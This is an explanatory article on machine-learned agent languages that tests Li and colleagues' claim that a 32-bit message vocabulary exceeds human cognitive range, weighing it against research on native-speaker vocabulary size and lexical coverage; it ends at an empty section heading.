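# Human vocabulary size as a yardstick for the interpretability of machine-learned agent languages

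## How agents invent signals, and the claim that some of their vocabularies are too large for people

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop among themselves because it helps them succeed at a shared task. An agent here is a trained program, usually a neural network, that observes, acts, and can send messages to other agents. Nobody tells the agents what any message should mean. In their review of the field's uses, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) describe it as the study of how systems resembling human language arise from scratch among agents that learn by reinforcement, which means trying things out and receiving reward when the outcome is good.

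People who build such agents often want to know what the messages mean. A message is interpretable if a person can understand it well enough to predict its effect or use it. One way to judge whether people could ever interpret a whole signalling system is to compare the number of possible messages with the number of words people know. Sheng Li, Yutai Zhou, Ross Allen and Mykel Kochenderfer did this in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One message format they tried allowed about four billion messages, a vocabulary size they described as "beyond human's cognitive range".

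### One sender and one receiver

The simplest setting is the signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker describes an object, and a listener must pick it out from several options. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, credits this game with shaping much of the research in computer science.

Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni gave both roles to neural networks in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2017). The sender network received two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with the target marked, and sent one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver network got the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and pointed at one of them. If it pointed at the target, both networks received a reward. The photographs came from about 500 object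 categories, and the reward was the networks' only guidance on how to use the symbols.

A simplified version shows how symbols can acquire meaning. Suppose there are only dogs and cars, and only two symbols, A and B. At first the sender picks a symbol at random, the receiver guesses, and they succeed half the time. Each success adjusts the networks' weights to make the choices that led to it slightly more likely. If the sender emitted A for a dog and the receiver pointed at the dog, the sender becomes more likely to use A for dogs, and the receiver becomes more likely to point at dogs after A. The next time the sender sees a dog, the pair has better than even odds of succeeding, and another success strengthens the link. After enough rounds, the pair settles on A for dogs and B for cars.

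The opposite pairing would have earned the same reward. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, use the word "emergent" because the symbols start with neither meanings nor rules of use and acquire both through play. Since the pairing is arbitrary, an outsider cannot infer a symbol's meaning from its form. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, report that even agents have often failed to understand each other's protocols when researchers trained them separately and then put them together. A person reading a log of messages is in roughly the same position, and is also not built like the sender.

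In more recent experiments, agents do much more than point at pictures. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents forage in a shared grid world, where each has only partial knowledge of its surroundings and of the other agents. They must cooperate to pick up valuable targets or to carry out actions in the right order, and they learn to act and to signal at the same time. Agents built on large language models can write to each other in ordinary English, so they don't need to invent a language. Unfamiliar codes are mainly a problem with agents that start without one, and researchers have long complained about them. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that complex agents often communicate successfully while using very opaque codes.

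### One-hot, bit-string and continuous messages

The format the designer chooses determines how many messages a system allows. A symbol is one unit from the fixed set an agent can send. A message is everything the agent sends at one time, whether one symbol or a string of them. The message space is the set of all messages the format permits, including those no agent ever sends.

A one-hot message picks one option from a list. Engineers write it as a row of zeros with a single one, so with five places the message 00100 means "option three". A row of *b* places gives *b* possible messages. This format is the closest to choosing a word from a dictionary, and *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* calls it the current standard for discrete tokens. According to the same paper, these tokens keep agents from understanding tokens they have not met before. The reason is that every one-hot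 message differs equally from every other, so the form of an unfamiliar message gives no hint that its meaning is close to that of a familiar one.

A bit-string message also consists of zeros and ones, but any number of the places may hold a one. With five places, 01101, 00000 and 11111 are all valid messages. Each place doubles the number of possible messages, so five places give 32 and *b* places give 2^*b*. Messages in the two formats can look identical, and the difference in the number of possible messages is modest when they are short. At 32 places, a one-hot message has 32 possible values and a bit-string has 4,294,967,296.

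A continuous message is a list of real numbers, such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, 2.45, −0.66), with no fixed set of symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel in effect fuses the two agents into one large network, because the message works like any other internal layer and gives each agent access to the other's internal states. This makes training easier, since a learning signal can pass from the receiver's error back through the message to the sender. It does little to help a human reader, because the numbers may never repeat exactly. A discrete channel separates the two networks, so each agent must learn from the reward alone. Lazaridou and Baroni add that discrete symbols provide a starting point for linking the agents' code to human languages, which are all discrete.

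Designers can also let agents send several symbols in a row. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) gives the usual formal definitions, in which a vocabulary is a finite set of symbols, each symbol is a "word", and a message is a finite sequence of words. With a vocabulary of *V* symbols and messages of exactly *T* symbols, there are *V*^*T* possible messages, so a hundred symbols in messages of three give a million. Li and colleagues instead count every complete bit-string as one vocabulary item, so a format with only two symbols has billions of words.

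*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review, notes that early experiments used one-bit messages because their puzzles needed so little information, and that harder problems require a larger vocabulary. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents with two available symbols succeeded in 19.84% of cases, while agents with ten succeeded in 76.09%. The paper also notes that a smaller set may push agents toward a shared convention, because they have to reuse the symbols they have. So a designer who shrinks the vocabulary to make it easier for people to read may reduce the agents' performance, at least below some vocabulary size.

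### Compositional and holistic codes

Two agent languages with the same number of messages can differ greatly in how much there is to learn. In a compositional code, parts of a message have their own meanings, which combine to form the meaning of the whole. In the 2019 review's example, a speaker that has one piece of signal for "red" and another for "box" can describe a red box even if it never encountered one in training. In a holistic code, each message has a meaning only as a whole, so knowing one message doesn't help with understanding another.

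The reduction in vocabulary from composition grows quickly with the number of attributes. If objects vary in colour, shape and style, with four possible values for each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible objects. A compositional code needs 12 meaningful parts and a rule for combining them, while a holistic code needs 64 separate signals. With ten such attributes, the compositional code needs 40 parts and the holistic code needs 1,048,576 signals.

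Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Havrylov and Titov in which agents could send strings of symbols and developed a layered code. The signal for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which 5261 referred to food, 2250 to baked food and 5211 to pizzas. Someone who had worked out the first number would know part of the signal for every other food in the system.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), by Kottur, Moura, Lee and Batra, documents the holistic case well. One agent saw an object from a set of only 64, and another had to learn certain attributes of it by asking questions. When the answering agent had more symbols than there were objects, it mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the entire object. The pair 14 and 31 stood for a filled red triangle, and so did the pair 40 and 1. None of these symbols meant "red"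 or "triangle" by itself. The scheme worked on familiar objects but failed on new combinations of attributes, because the agents had never agreed on codes for them. Kottur and colleagues called the result "highly non-human intuitive".

### What Li and colleagues built and tested

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether discrete messages can replace continuous ones. Most earlier systems for cooperating agents used continuous messages, which Li and colleagues thought could carry more information but were harder to interpret as a result. They therefore designed a method for producing discrete messages and compared the formats on the same tasks.

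In their method, a message starts as the numerical output of a neural network that has processed what the agent observes. For a one-hot message, the network produces one number per option, and the program picks the option with the largest number. If the outputs for five options are 0.2, 1.1, 3.4, −0.5 and 0.9, the third is largest, so the agent sends 00100. This operation is called "arg max", the position of the maximum. It discards everything else in the output, including how much larger the top number was than the next. For a bit-string, the program makes the same kind of choice between zero and one at every position.

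Each agent then broadcasts its message to the whole team. Each receiver uses a mechanism called self-attention to weight the incoming messages by how relevant they appear to its own situation. The weights add up to one, so if three messages have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, most of the combined information comes from the first. The receiver chooses its action based on this combination. To increase the team's reward, training adjusts how the agents turn observations into messages, weight the messages they receive and choose actions.

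The three tasks require agents to communicate different things. In Pulling Levers, agents each pull a lever at the same moment, and their reward depends on how many different levers they pull. Each agent knows only its own identity number. With five agents and five levers, independent random choices would cover about 3.4 different levers on average, and the agents can do reliably better only if they find out who else is present and divide the levers up. In Predator-Prey, predators with limited views must coordinate a hunt. In Multi-Walker, several two-legged robots carry one long package, and each must keep its balance while adjusting to what its neighbours are doing.

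Overall, they found that discrete messages performed comparably to continuous ones with a much smaller vocabulary, but the ranking of formats varied by task. In Pulling Levers, the 32-bit strings were the best of the discrete messages. In Multi-Walker, longer bit-strings did worse, and one-hot messages about matched continuous ones. A possible explanation is that every additional bit is one more decision for the agent to learn from the same reward, which helps when the task depends on telling many individuals apart and hurts when it depends on balance and timing. The four-billion-message vocabulary belongs to one format that did well in one of the tasks, and the agents in that task could never come near to using all of those messages.

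How much performance designers generally give up by choosing discrete messages is still an open question. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, trained agents on different sets of images and had one agent reconstruct a picture from another's message. Strings of 32 discrete tokens gave average errors 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% lower than continuous messages on three image collections. But a more sophisticated continuous system, a variational autoencoder, beat the discrete messages. These results support Li and colleagues insofar as they show that discrete messages need not reduce performance, but they don't show that discrete messages are better in general.

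### The comparison with human vocabulary

The remark about human vocabulary comes up in the discussion of Pulling Levers, where Li and colleagues had just found that their best discrete format was also the one with by far the most possible messages. It takes up only a few lines. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The 32-bit protocol has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, words.
2. Native speakers of English know about 20,000 words.
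3. Between 6,000 and 7,000 words suffice for most communication.
4. These figures mark the range of human cognition for vocabulary.
5. People can interpret a language whose vocabulary falls inside that range, and cannot interpret one whose vocabulary falls outside it.

These imply that people cannot interpret the 32-bit protocol. The human figures come from outside the experiments and count the words people know. Using them to infer how many words people could know depends on the phrase "beyond human's cognitive range".

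The paper never states the premise that links vocabulary size to interpretability, but it is fair to infer it. The paper's declared motive is interpretability, and the comparison with human vocabulary is relevant to that motive only if a vocabulary larger than a person's is supposed to make a protocol harder for people to interpret. Still, the wording does not commit Li and colleagues to the full premise. They may have meant only that four billion words are too many, and have had no view on whether people could read a protocol with 5,000. The premise makes two separate claims, that a small enough vocabulary is sufficient for interpretation and that it is necessary, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

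Their wider case for interpretability rests instead on the messages being discrete. They argue that letting agents learn a discrete protocol can make their communication more interpretable to human designers and other agents, and they propose a way for a person to send such messages to the agents. Sheng Li's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Structured cooperative multi-agent coordination* (2022), also presents the work as a study of discrete message communication and its interpretability. Chen, Yang and colleagues likewise credit discrete formats, both one-hot and binary, with making agent communication more interpretable to humans, and set no limit on the number of messages.

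The general argument for discrete messages and the comparison with human vocabulary lead to different conclusions about 32-bit strings. A 32-bit string is as discrete as a one-hot message, so by the first argument it should be easier to interpret than a list of real numbers. By the second, a vocabulary of 4.3 billion such strings is hopelessly large. Both arguments make sense if discreteness helps people by letting them record each message, note the situations in which it occurs, and build something like a dictionary. This only works if the dictionary is of manageable length. Reading 4.3 billion entries at one per second would take about 136 years. If each entry has its own unrelated meaning, as in a holistic code, the comparison with human vocabulary is sound, and the exact human figure hardly matters.

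It matters much more for shorter messages. The threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the number of words, which is the number of bits needed to give each word its own bit-string. This is 12.6 bits for 6,000 words and 12.8 for 7,000, so the threshold for most communication is between 12 and 13 bits. For 20,000 words it is 14.3 bits.

| Bits in the message | Possible messages | Position against the human figures |
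|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | far below both |
| 12 | 4,096 | below 6,000 |
| 13 | 8,192 | above 7,000, below 20,000 |
| 14 | 16,384 | above 7,000, below 20,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | above 20,000 |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | about 215,000 times 20,000 |

Taken at face value, the argument implies that a 12-bit protocol is small enough for people and a 15-bit protocol is too large. The answer for 13 and 14 bits is unclear because Li and colleagues give two human figures and do not indicate which one is the limit. The table also shows that the conclusion about 32 bits depends little on the exact human figures. If native speakers knew ten times as many words as Li and colleagues supposed, the limit would rise by only 3.3 bits, to between 17 and 18. The limit applies to the number of possible messages, whatever the width of the format, so a one-hot message would need more than 20,000 places to exceed it.

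The passage stands in the version of the paper that Li and colleagues posted in February 2021. The paper went on to appear under the same title at the 2022 International Conference on Robotics and Automation, where the proceedings list it as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022). It is the one explicit statement of the comparison known. Others have come near it. Peters and colleagues write that natural language encodes complex information in a "humanly manageable amount of utterances", and Chen, Yang and colleagues use almost the same words, but neither survey gives a figure or draws a line. (Utterances are also an odd thing to count, since people can produce an unlimited number of sentences from a limited stock of words.)

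Chen, Jiang and colleagues had perhaps the best opportunity to repeat the comparison, but they do not discuss whether a person could learn their system's messages. They cite Li and colleagues for a "human-like" way of generating discrete messages, then build a system whose messages are strings of 32 tokens. For images of handwritten digits, they draw the tokens from a codebook of 512 entries, which permits 512^32 different messages, a number with 87 digits.

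## What a "word" is, and how many words native speakers know

The second premise of the argument is that native speakers of English know about 20,000 words. Li and colleagues give this number without saying what counts as a word, which makes a large difference. *Measuring Native-Speaker Vocabulary Size* (2021), a review of more than a century of research, reports estimates for adults ranging from 12,000 to well over 200,000 words. Adults' actual vocabularies vary much less than that. Most of the range comes from differences in what researchers count and how they test for it.

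### Word forms, lemmas and word families

The number of words a person knows depends on whether we count word forms, lemmas or word families. *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?* (Nation, 2006) gives the example of *abbreviate*, *abbreviates*, *abbreviated*, *abbreviating*, *abbreviation* and *abbreviations*. A word form is any distinct spelling, so these are six word forms. A lemma is a dictionary headword together with its inflected forms, so they make up two lemmas, the verb *abbreviate* with four forms and the noun *abbreviation* with two. A word family is a base word with its inflected and derived forms, so all six belong to one family.

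Some families are very large. Nation places 26 other forms in the family of *nation*, including *nationwide* and *internationalism*. Researchers count this way because a person who knows one member can usually work out the others. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) give the example that a reader who learned the technical verb *diazotize* would also understand *diazotization* and *diazotizable*. The number of families is thus a measure of how many separate items a person has had to learn, but a rough one, because knowing *nation* doesn't tell anyone exactly what *internationalism* means, and because researchers disagree about where a family ends. Brysbaert and colleagues give *move* and *motion*, and *abbey*, *abbot* and *abbess*, as doubtful cases.

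Researchers also have to decide what counts as knowing a word. The easiest standard is recognising a string of letters as a real word. A harder one is understanding the word, either by choosing its meaning from a list or by explaining it unaided. The hardest is producing the word when it is needed. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that people can use about half of the words they recognise, or fewer.

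A person who wants to read agents' messages only needs to understand them, but someone who wants to send messages to the agents, as Li and colleagues propose, also needs to produce them. Recognising that a message belongs to the agents' code would help little with either task.

### Where the figure of 20,000 comes from

Li and colleagues took the figure from a 2008 study by Rosenberg and Tunney, who wanted to know whether people use rare words to attract partners. They had 85 students imagine meeting a person in a photograph and then write about starting university. Men who had imagined a romantic encounter with a young woman used rarer words than men who had imagined chatting with an older one. Rosenberg and Tunney were not trying to measure vocabulary size. They discussed it because people seem to know many more words than they need, and sexual display might explain the surplus.

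In their introduction, Rosenberg and Tunney cite the psychologist Steven Pinker for the claim that an adult English speaker may well know 100,000 words. They also write that a well-educated native speaker knows about 20,000 word families, a figure they describe as conservative, citing Goulden, Nation and Read's *How large can a receptive vocabulary be?* (1990) and Zechmeister, Chronis and colleagues (1995). Nation had written nearly the same sentence, with the same two citations, two years before Rosenberg and Tunney. They cite his article elsewhere, so they probably took the figure from him.

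Neither of the cited studies seems to have found 20,000. Goulden and colleagues estimated that well-educated adults know around 17,000 base words, which is in effect a count of word families, since each base word heads a family. Brysbaert and colleagues report that this estimate came from 20 university graduates, whose individual results ranged from 13,200 to 20,700 with a mean of 17,200. Zechmeister and colleagues used the main entries in a medium-sized dictionary as their unit, and Brysbaert and colleagues list their result as 12,000.

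In *Vocabulary Size, Text Coverage and Word Lists*, Nation and Waring (1997) cited Goulden's study for the statement that a university graduate knows around 20,000 word families. They also offered a rule of thumb, that native speakers add roughly 1,000 families a year until they reach about 20,000, and warned that these figures were very rough. The 20,000 figure fits the rule of thumb better than it fits either measurement.

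| Source | Whose vocabulary | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulden and colleagues, 1990 | well-educated adult native speakers | base words | about 17,000 |
| Nation and Waring, 1997 | university graduates | word families | about 20,000 |
| Nation, 2006 | well-educated native speakers | word families | about 20,000 |
| Rosenberg and Tunney, 2008, introduction | well-educated native speakers | word families | about 20,000 |
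| Rosenberg and Tunney, 2008, abstract | the average human | word families | about 20,000 |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | the average native speaker of English | none given | about 20,000 |

Two further changes happened after 2006. Rosenberg and Tunney wrote of well-educated English speakers in their introduction but of the average human in their abstract. Li and colleagues sensibly went back to native speakers of English, but they kept the word "average" and dropped "word families", so a reader will take the number to mean words. *What does implication mean?*, a study of undergraduates' vocabulary, also drops the unit when it cites Goulden's study for a figure of 20,000 words.

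### How researchers estimate a vocabulary

Researchers can't test a person on every word in a language, so they test a sample and scale up the result. Brysbaert and colleagues describe a simple case from 1946. Hartmann took 50 words from a dictionary of 400,000, one from the same position on every fortieth page, and asked 106 undergraduates what they meant. On average, the students could explain 26.9 of the 50, or 53.8%. Hartmann applied that percentage to the whole dictionary and concluded that they knew about 215,000 words.

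The arithmetic is right, but the estimate included names, inflected forms, derived words and compounds, which Hartmann's dictionary listed as separate entries. Goulden and colleagues used a later edition and removed much more. According to Brysbaert and colleagues, the dictionary had 267,000 lemmas, and removing names and repeated spellings left 208,000, of which only 54,000 were base words. The graduates' mean of 17,200 is a little under a third of those base words. Most of the difference between 215,000 and 17,200 therefore comes from what the researchers counted, and we can infer very little from it about whether students in 1946 knew more words.

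Choosing words by their position on the page introduces another error. Common words have longer entries than rare ones, so they are more likely to be chosen, and people are more likely to know them. *Measuring the vocabulary size of native speakers of English in New Zealand* traces this objection to Thorndike in 1924. It also reports that one early study credited first-graders with 16,900 basic words, which Lorge and Chall reduced to 6,500 after correcting for the sampling and for the kinds of words counted.

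Estimates also depend on how the test checks that people know the words. Goulden and colleagues asked people to tick the words they knew, and required explanations only for the five rarest words ticked. Milton and Treffers-Daller (2013), in *Vocabulary size revisited*, gave the same test to 178 students at three British universities, but asked for a synonym, explanation or example of use for every word ticked, and marked all the answers. Some students confidently gave wrong answers. One thought *nubile* meant quick on one's feet, and another explained *hostile* as making someone welcome.

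When every answer was checked, first-year students knew an average of only about 9,800 word families. Each word in the main part of the test stood for 500 families. Students wrongly explained 4.2 words on average, so accepting those answers would have added about 2,000 families, less than a third of the gap between 9,800 and Goulden's 17,200. Milton and Treffers-Daller suggest that students guessed less because they knew someone would check. Age and education may also have played a part, since Goulden's participants had already graduated. There were only 20 of them, so they could easily have been unusually well-read.

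Choosing a word's meaning from a list is easier than defining the word, and guessing can raise the score. *Measuring the vocabulary size of native speakers of English in New Zealand* tested 243 pupils aged 13 to 18 on 100 words, each with four possible meanings. For *emir*, the options were a long-tailed bird, a woman who looks after other people's children, a Middle Eastern chief and a house made of ice. Each correct answer counted for 200 word families. The mean score was 59.5, which gives about 11,900 families, and the 17-year-olds averaged about 13,400.

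These estimates are probably too high, as the study acknowledges. A pupil who guessed every answer at random would get about 25 right and appear to know 5,000 word families. If the pupils guessed at random whenever they didn't know a word, the true average would be about 9,200, close to the British result. *Limitations of Size and Levels Tests of Written Receptive Vocabulary Knowledge* (Stoeckel, McLean and Nation, 2020) also lists guessing as a source of error, along with small samples of words and the assumption that a person who knows one member of a family understands all of them.

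### A larger test, with lemmas and families

Brysbaert and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing many more people on many more words. They compiled a list of 61,800 English lemmas that non-specialists might want to know, leaving out names and obscure technical terms, and tested 221,268 people online. Each participant saw 67 words from the list mixed with 33 invented ones and marked the words they knew.

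To correct for guessing, the researchers scored each session by subtracting the share of invented words marked as known from the share of real words marked as known. Someone who marked 50 of the 67 real words (74.6%) and one of the 33 invented ones (3.0%) would score 71.6%, which corresponds to about 44,000 of the 61,800 lemmas. Different participants saw different words, so their answers together covered the whole list.

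The median score for 20-year-old native speakers of American English was 68.0%, or 42,000 lemmas. Brysbaert and colleagues grouped the lemmas into families as broadly as they reasonably could. All 325 lemmas containing *man*, such as *repairman* and *craftsmanship*, counted towards the family of *man*. This reduced the list to about 18,300 families, of which the median 20-year-old knew 11,100.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
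|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas, age 20 | 27,100 | 42,000 | 51,700 |
| Lemmas, age 60 | 35,100 | 48,200 | 56,400 |
| Word families, age 20 | 6,100 | 11,100 | 14,900 |
| Word families, age 60 | 9,000 | 13,400 | 16,700 |

The median 60-year-old knew about 6,000 more lemmas than the median 20-year-old, or roughly one more for every two days of the 40 years between them. These were different people, so the gap is indirect evidence that individuals keep learning words.

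On these results, 20,000 is a poor estimate whichever unit Li and colleagues had in mind. 95% of 20-year-olds recognised well over 20,000 lemmas, while even 60-year-olds at the 95th percentile knew fewer than 20,000 families. That is partly because Brysbaert and colleagues defined families so broadly that their whole list contained fewer than 20,000. Goulden and colleagues defined them more narrowly, which helps to explain why their estimate of 17,200 falls between the newer figures for families and lemmas. The figure of 20,000 happens to be close to the number of lemmas a typical 20-year-old can use, which is roughly 21,000 if people can use about half the words they recognise.

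The test's participants were volunteers, and people who take vocabulary tests for fun probably know more words than most (some took this one more than 100 times). They also only had to mark the words they knew, without showing that they knew the meanings. Brysbaert and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper estimates, and note that "knowing" a word here can mean only knowing that it exists. The figure of 42,000 words is therefore too high for judging whether people can interpret messages.

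In another respect, the figures may be too low, because the list left out names, of which people may know thousands or tens of thousands. It also left out expressions such as *kick the bucket*, whose meanings people can't work out from the separate words. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that people know about 4,200 of these, which is 10% of the number of lemmas. They didn't test this, but based the 10% on another study, which found about 500 such expressions among the 5,000 most frequent words of English.

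### Estimates for other languages

Studies of other languages have mostly produced higher numbers of lemmas. *The Size of the Native Lithuanian Vocabulary of the 11th Grade Students* used 242 responses to a test and survey to estimate that these pupils know about 51,400 lemmas. *Vocabulary Size of Czech Native Speakers*, by Blahuš, Jakubíček and colleagues, estimated a minimum of about 57,000. A German study that Brysbaert and colleagues discuss estimated that adults know 73,000 lemmas, 33,000 of which could not be divided into smaller meaningful parts.

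The German estimate is nearly twice the American one, but this is more likely to come from the length of the word lists than from Germans knowing more words. Nobody can score more words than the list contains, and the estimates rise with the length of the list. The English researchers' list had 61,800 lemmas, the Czech list had 100,000 candidates and the German list had 117,000. Compounds probably don't explain the whole difference. German writes many of them as single words, which increases the number of lemmas, but this should not affect the number of indivisible words. The German figure for those, 33,000, is still three times the American figure for base words, the nearest equivalent.

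The Czech study gives some direct evidence of this. Blahuš and colleagues took the 100,000 most frequent candidates from a collection of web pages and had native speakers mark which were ordinary Czech words. The annotators accepted 87% of the 15,000 most frequent and still accepted 33% of the last 20,000, so a longer list would probably have produced a higher estimate. The sample was small and unusual, with seven annotators per analysed batch, most of them linguistics students in their twenties. The study also counted the same spelling twice if it belonged to two parts of speech. Still, Blahuš and colleagues fairly criticise statements like the one in the second premise. They call it "highly insufficient" to say that a native speaker simply knows around 20,000 words without giving a good deal of context.

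### How much the unit matters for agent languages

The median 20-year-old in Brysbaert and colleagues' test knew an estimated 11,100 word families, or 42,000 lemmas. Including inflected forms raises the estimate to about 71,400. The argument's limit on bit-string messages therefore depends on which unit is counted.

| Unit | Words a 20-year-old knows | Bits needed to give each its own string |
|---|---|---|
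| Word families | 11,100 | 13.4 |
| Lemmas | 42,000 | 15.4 |
| Word forms | 71,400 | 16.1 |

More than one of these units is defensible. Li and colleagues count every distinct bit-string as a separate item, which is like counting every distinct spelling as a word, so the comparable human figure should be 71,400 word forms. But people don't learn each form separately. Because English has regular endings, someone who learns *walk* can learn *walks* and *walked* with little extra effort.

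Each message in a holistic code must be learned separately, so the figure for word families is the fairer comparison, with some allowance for the names and fixed expressions that people also learn one by one. The larger figures are more relevant for a compositional code.

For codes of between about 10,000 and 50,000 symbols, the choice between counting word families and counting lemmas can reverse the conclusion. A code with 30,000 symbols has nearly three times as many symbols as a typical 20-year-old knows word families, but well under the number of lemmas they know. Comparisons between human vocabulary and a code of that size therefore need to state which unit they use and why. The figure of 20,000 is not enough without a unit.

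How words are counted makes little difference when comparing human vocabulary with a code of 32-bit strings. Even if Hartmann had been right that undergraduates know 215,000 words, the code would still have about 20,000 times as many possible strings.

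## How many words are enough to follow speech

The third premise is that 6,000 to 7,000 words suffice for most communication. This is Nation's 2006 estimate of how many word families a person needs to follow spoken English without help. He assumed that listeners must know 98% of the words they hear and calculated how large a vocabulary that takes. The 98% assumption has turned out to be the weaker part of the estimate.

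### Lexical coverage

Lexical coverage is the share of the running words in a text or conversation that a person knows, where running words include repetitions. For example, "The dog ran to the gate and the dog barked at the postman, who dropped the parcel and ran away" has 20 running words but only 13 different ones, because *the* occurs five times and *dog*, *ran* and *and* occur twice each. A learner who knows every word except *parcel* knows 19 of the 20 running words, or 95%, while a learner who knows every word except *the* knows only 15, or 75%, although both know 12 of the 13 different words.

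Coverage takes no account of how important each word is, as Schmitt, Cobb and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *How much vocabulary is needed to use English?* A learner who doesn't know *the* would probably understand a sentence better than one who doesn't know a more important word. But coverage does indicate how often a listener will meet an unknown word. In speech at 150 words a minute, a listener with 95% coverage meets seven or eight unknown words a minute, and one with 98% coverage meets three.

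### Why a few thousand words cover most speech

A fairly small vocabulary can give high coverage because people use some words far more often than others. This pattern approximately follows Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. If a language of *V* words followed the law exactly, its *k* most common words would cover a share of about (ln *k* + 0.58) / (ln *V* + 0.58) of running words, where ln is the natural logarithm.

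Under Zipf's law, the first 1,000 words of a 20,000-word language would cover 71% of the words in use. The second 1,000 would add just under 7 percentage points, and the third about 4. Spoken English is even more uneven when we count word families. Nation found that the first 1,000 families cover 81–84% of speech, the second 5–6% and the third 2–3%. The 5,000 families from the tenth to the fourteenth thousand together cover about 0.5%.

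Listeners can therefore follow a language whose vocabulary is much larger than their own, if its speakers use a small part of that vocabulary most of the time. The 7,000 families in the third premise are about an eighth of the 54,000 base words in Goulden and colleagues' dictionary.

### Nation's estimates

Nation sorted word families into fourteen lists of 1,000, roughly by how common they are in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million running words. A program then looked up each running word of a text in the lists. If the first three lists account for 95% of a text, someone who knows exactly those 3,000 families has 95% coverage of it.

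He applied this method to novels, newspapers, a children's film and about 200,000 words of New Zealand speech. Half of the speech came from radio phone-ins and interviews, and half from conversations between friends and family. He assumed that people would understand names without having learned them.

| Material | Word families for about 95% coverage | Word families for about 98% coverage |
|---|---|---|
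| Five novels together | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Newspapers | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| The film *Shrek* | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Radio phone-ins and interviews | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Conversation | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The last few thousand word families add little coverage. In conversation, 3,000 families cover 96.03% of running words and 7,000 cover 97.95%, so the additional 4,000 account for fewer than two in every hundred.

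Nation's materials probably made speech look slightly harder to follow than it is. The British National Corpus is 90% written, so his lists place everyday spoken words such as *hullo* and *pal* in the fourth thousand. They also place *Zealand* and *Wellington* in the ninth thousand, although New Zealanders use both often. He estimated that such local words lowered coverage by about 0.4 percentage points. Adding that back would bring coverage of conversation to 98% with 6,000 word families.

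Other collections of speech give similar results. Kaneko (2015), in *Vocabulary Size Required for the TOEFL iBT Listening Section*, found that 3,000 word families cover 95% of the words in the recordings of a widely used English test, and 6,000 cover 98%. Webb (2021) reviews such studies in *Research Investigating Lexical Coverage and Lexical Profiling* and reports that 3,000 to 4,000 families are consistently enough for 95% coverage of speech, including television, films and lectures.

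These vocabularies are much larger than that of any one film. *Shrek* uses only about 1,100 families, and 53% of them occur just once. Viewers need thousands more because they can't predict which rare words a film will contain. Beyond the 5,000 most common families, *Shrek* and *Toy Story* share only eight. Agents trained on one task communicate only about that task, so someone studying their code is more like a viewer preparing for one particular film. The figure of 6,000 to 7,000 may be too high for studying such a code.

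### Where the 98% threshold comes from

Nation took the 98% threshold from an experiment on reading and did not test any listeners. In that experiment, reported in *Unknown vocabulary density and reading comprehension*, Hu and Nation (2000) tested 66 students who were not native speakers of English. They replaced the less common words of a short story with invented ones to produce versions with 80%, 90% and 95% coverage, and left one version unchanged. To show adequate comprehension, a student had to answer 12 of 14 multiple-choice questions correctly and score at least 70 out of 124 on a written recall test.

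Nobody reached this standard at 80% coverage, and only a minority did at 90% or 95%. At 100%, 15 of 17 students passed the multiple-choice test and 10 passed the recall test. Hu and Nation fitted a statistical model to these results and calculated that most readers would understand the story at about 98%. Durbahn, Rodgers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexical coverage in L1 and L2 viewing comprehension* that Hu and Nation never tested a version with 98% coverage.

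Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues (2023), in *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension*, repeated Hu and Nation's experiment with 104 adults in Sri Lanka and could not fully reproduce the result. Stoeckel, Nicklin and colleagues (2025), in *A replication of Hu and Nation's (2002) coverage-comprehension study*, question whether the original students knew all the real words left in the story, since the study required only low vocabulary scores. If some of those words were unfamiliar, the students' true coverage was lower than Hu and Nation assumed, and 98% is too high a threshold.

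In *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025) gave the same story to 94 advanced learners and included a version with 98% lexical coverage.

| Coverage | Mean score out of 14 | Readers who scored 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.7 | 23% |
| 95% | 10.3 | 27% |
| 98% | 11.4 | 61% |
| 100% | 12.6 | 91% |

The differences in scores between 90%, 95% and 98% coverage were not statistically significant, and Webb and colleagues doubt that any threshold ensures adequate comprehension. But each group had only 22 to 28 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The lowest coverage at which most readers reached Hu and Nation's own pass mark of 12 was 98%. With a pass mark of 55%, however, 86% of readers passed at 90% coverage.

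In *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension*, Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe (2011) tested 661 readers and found that comprehension rose roughly in a straight line with the percentage of words they knew. This suggests that there is no natural cut-off, so the threshold depends on how well the reader needs to understand.

### Listening with lower coverage

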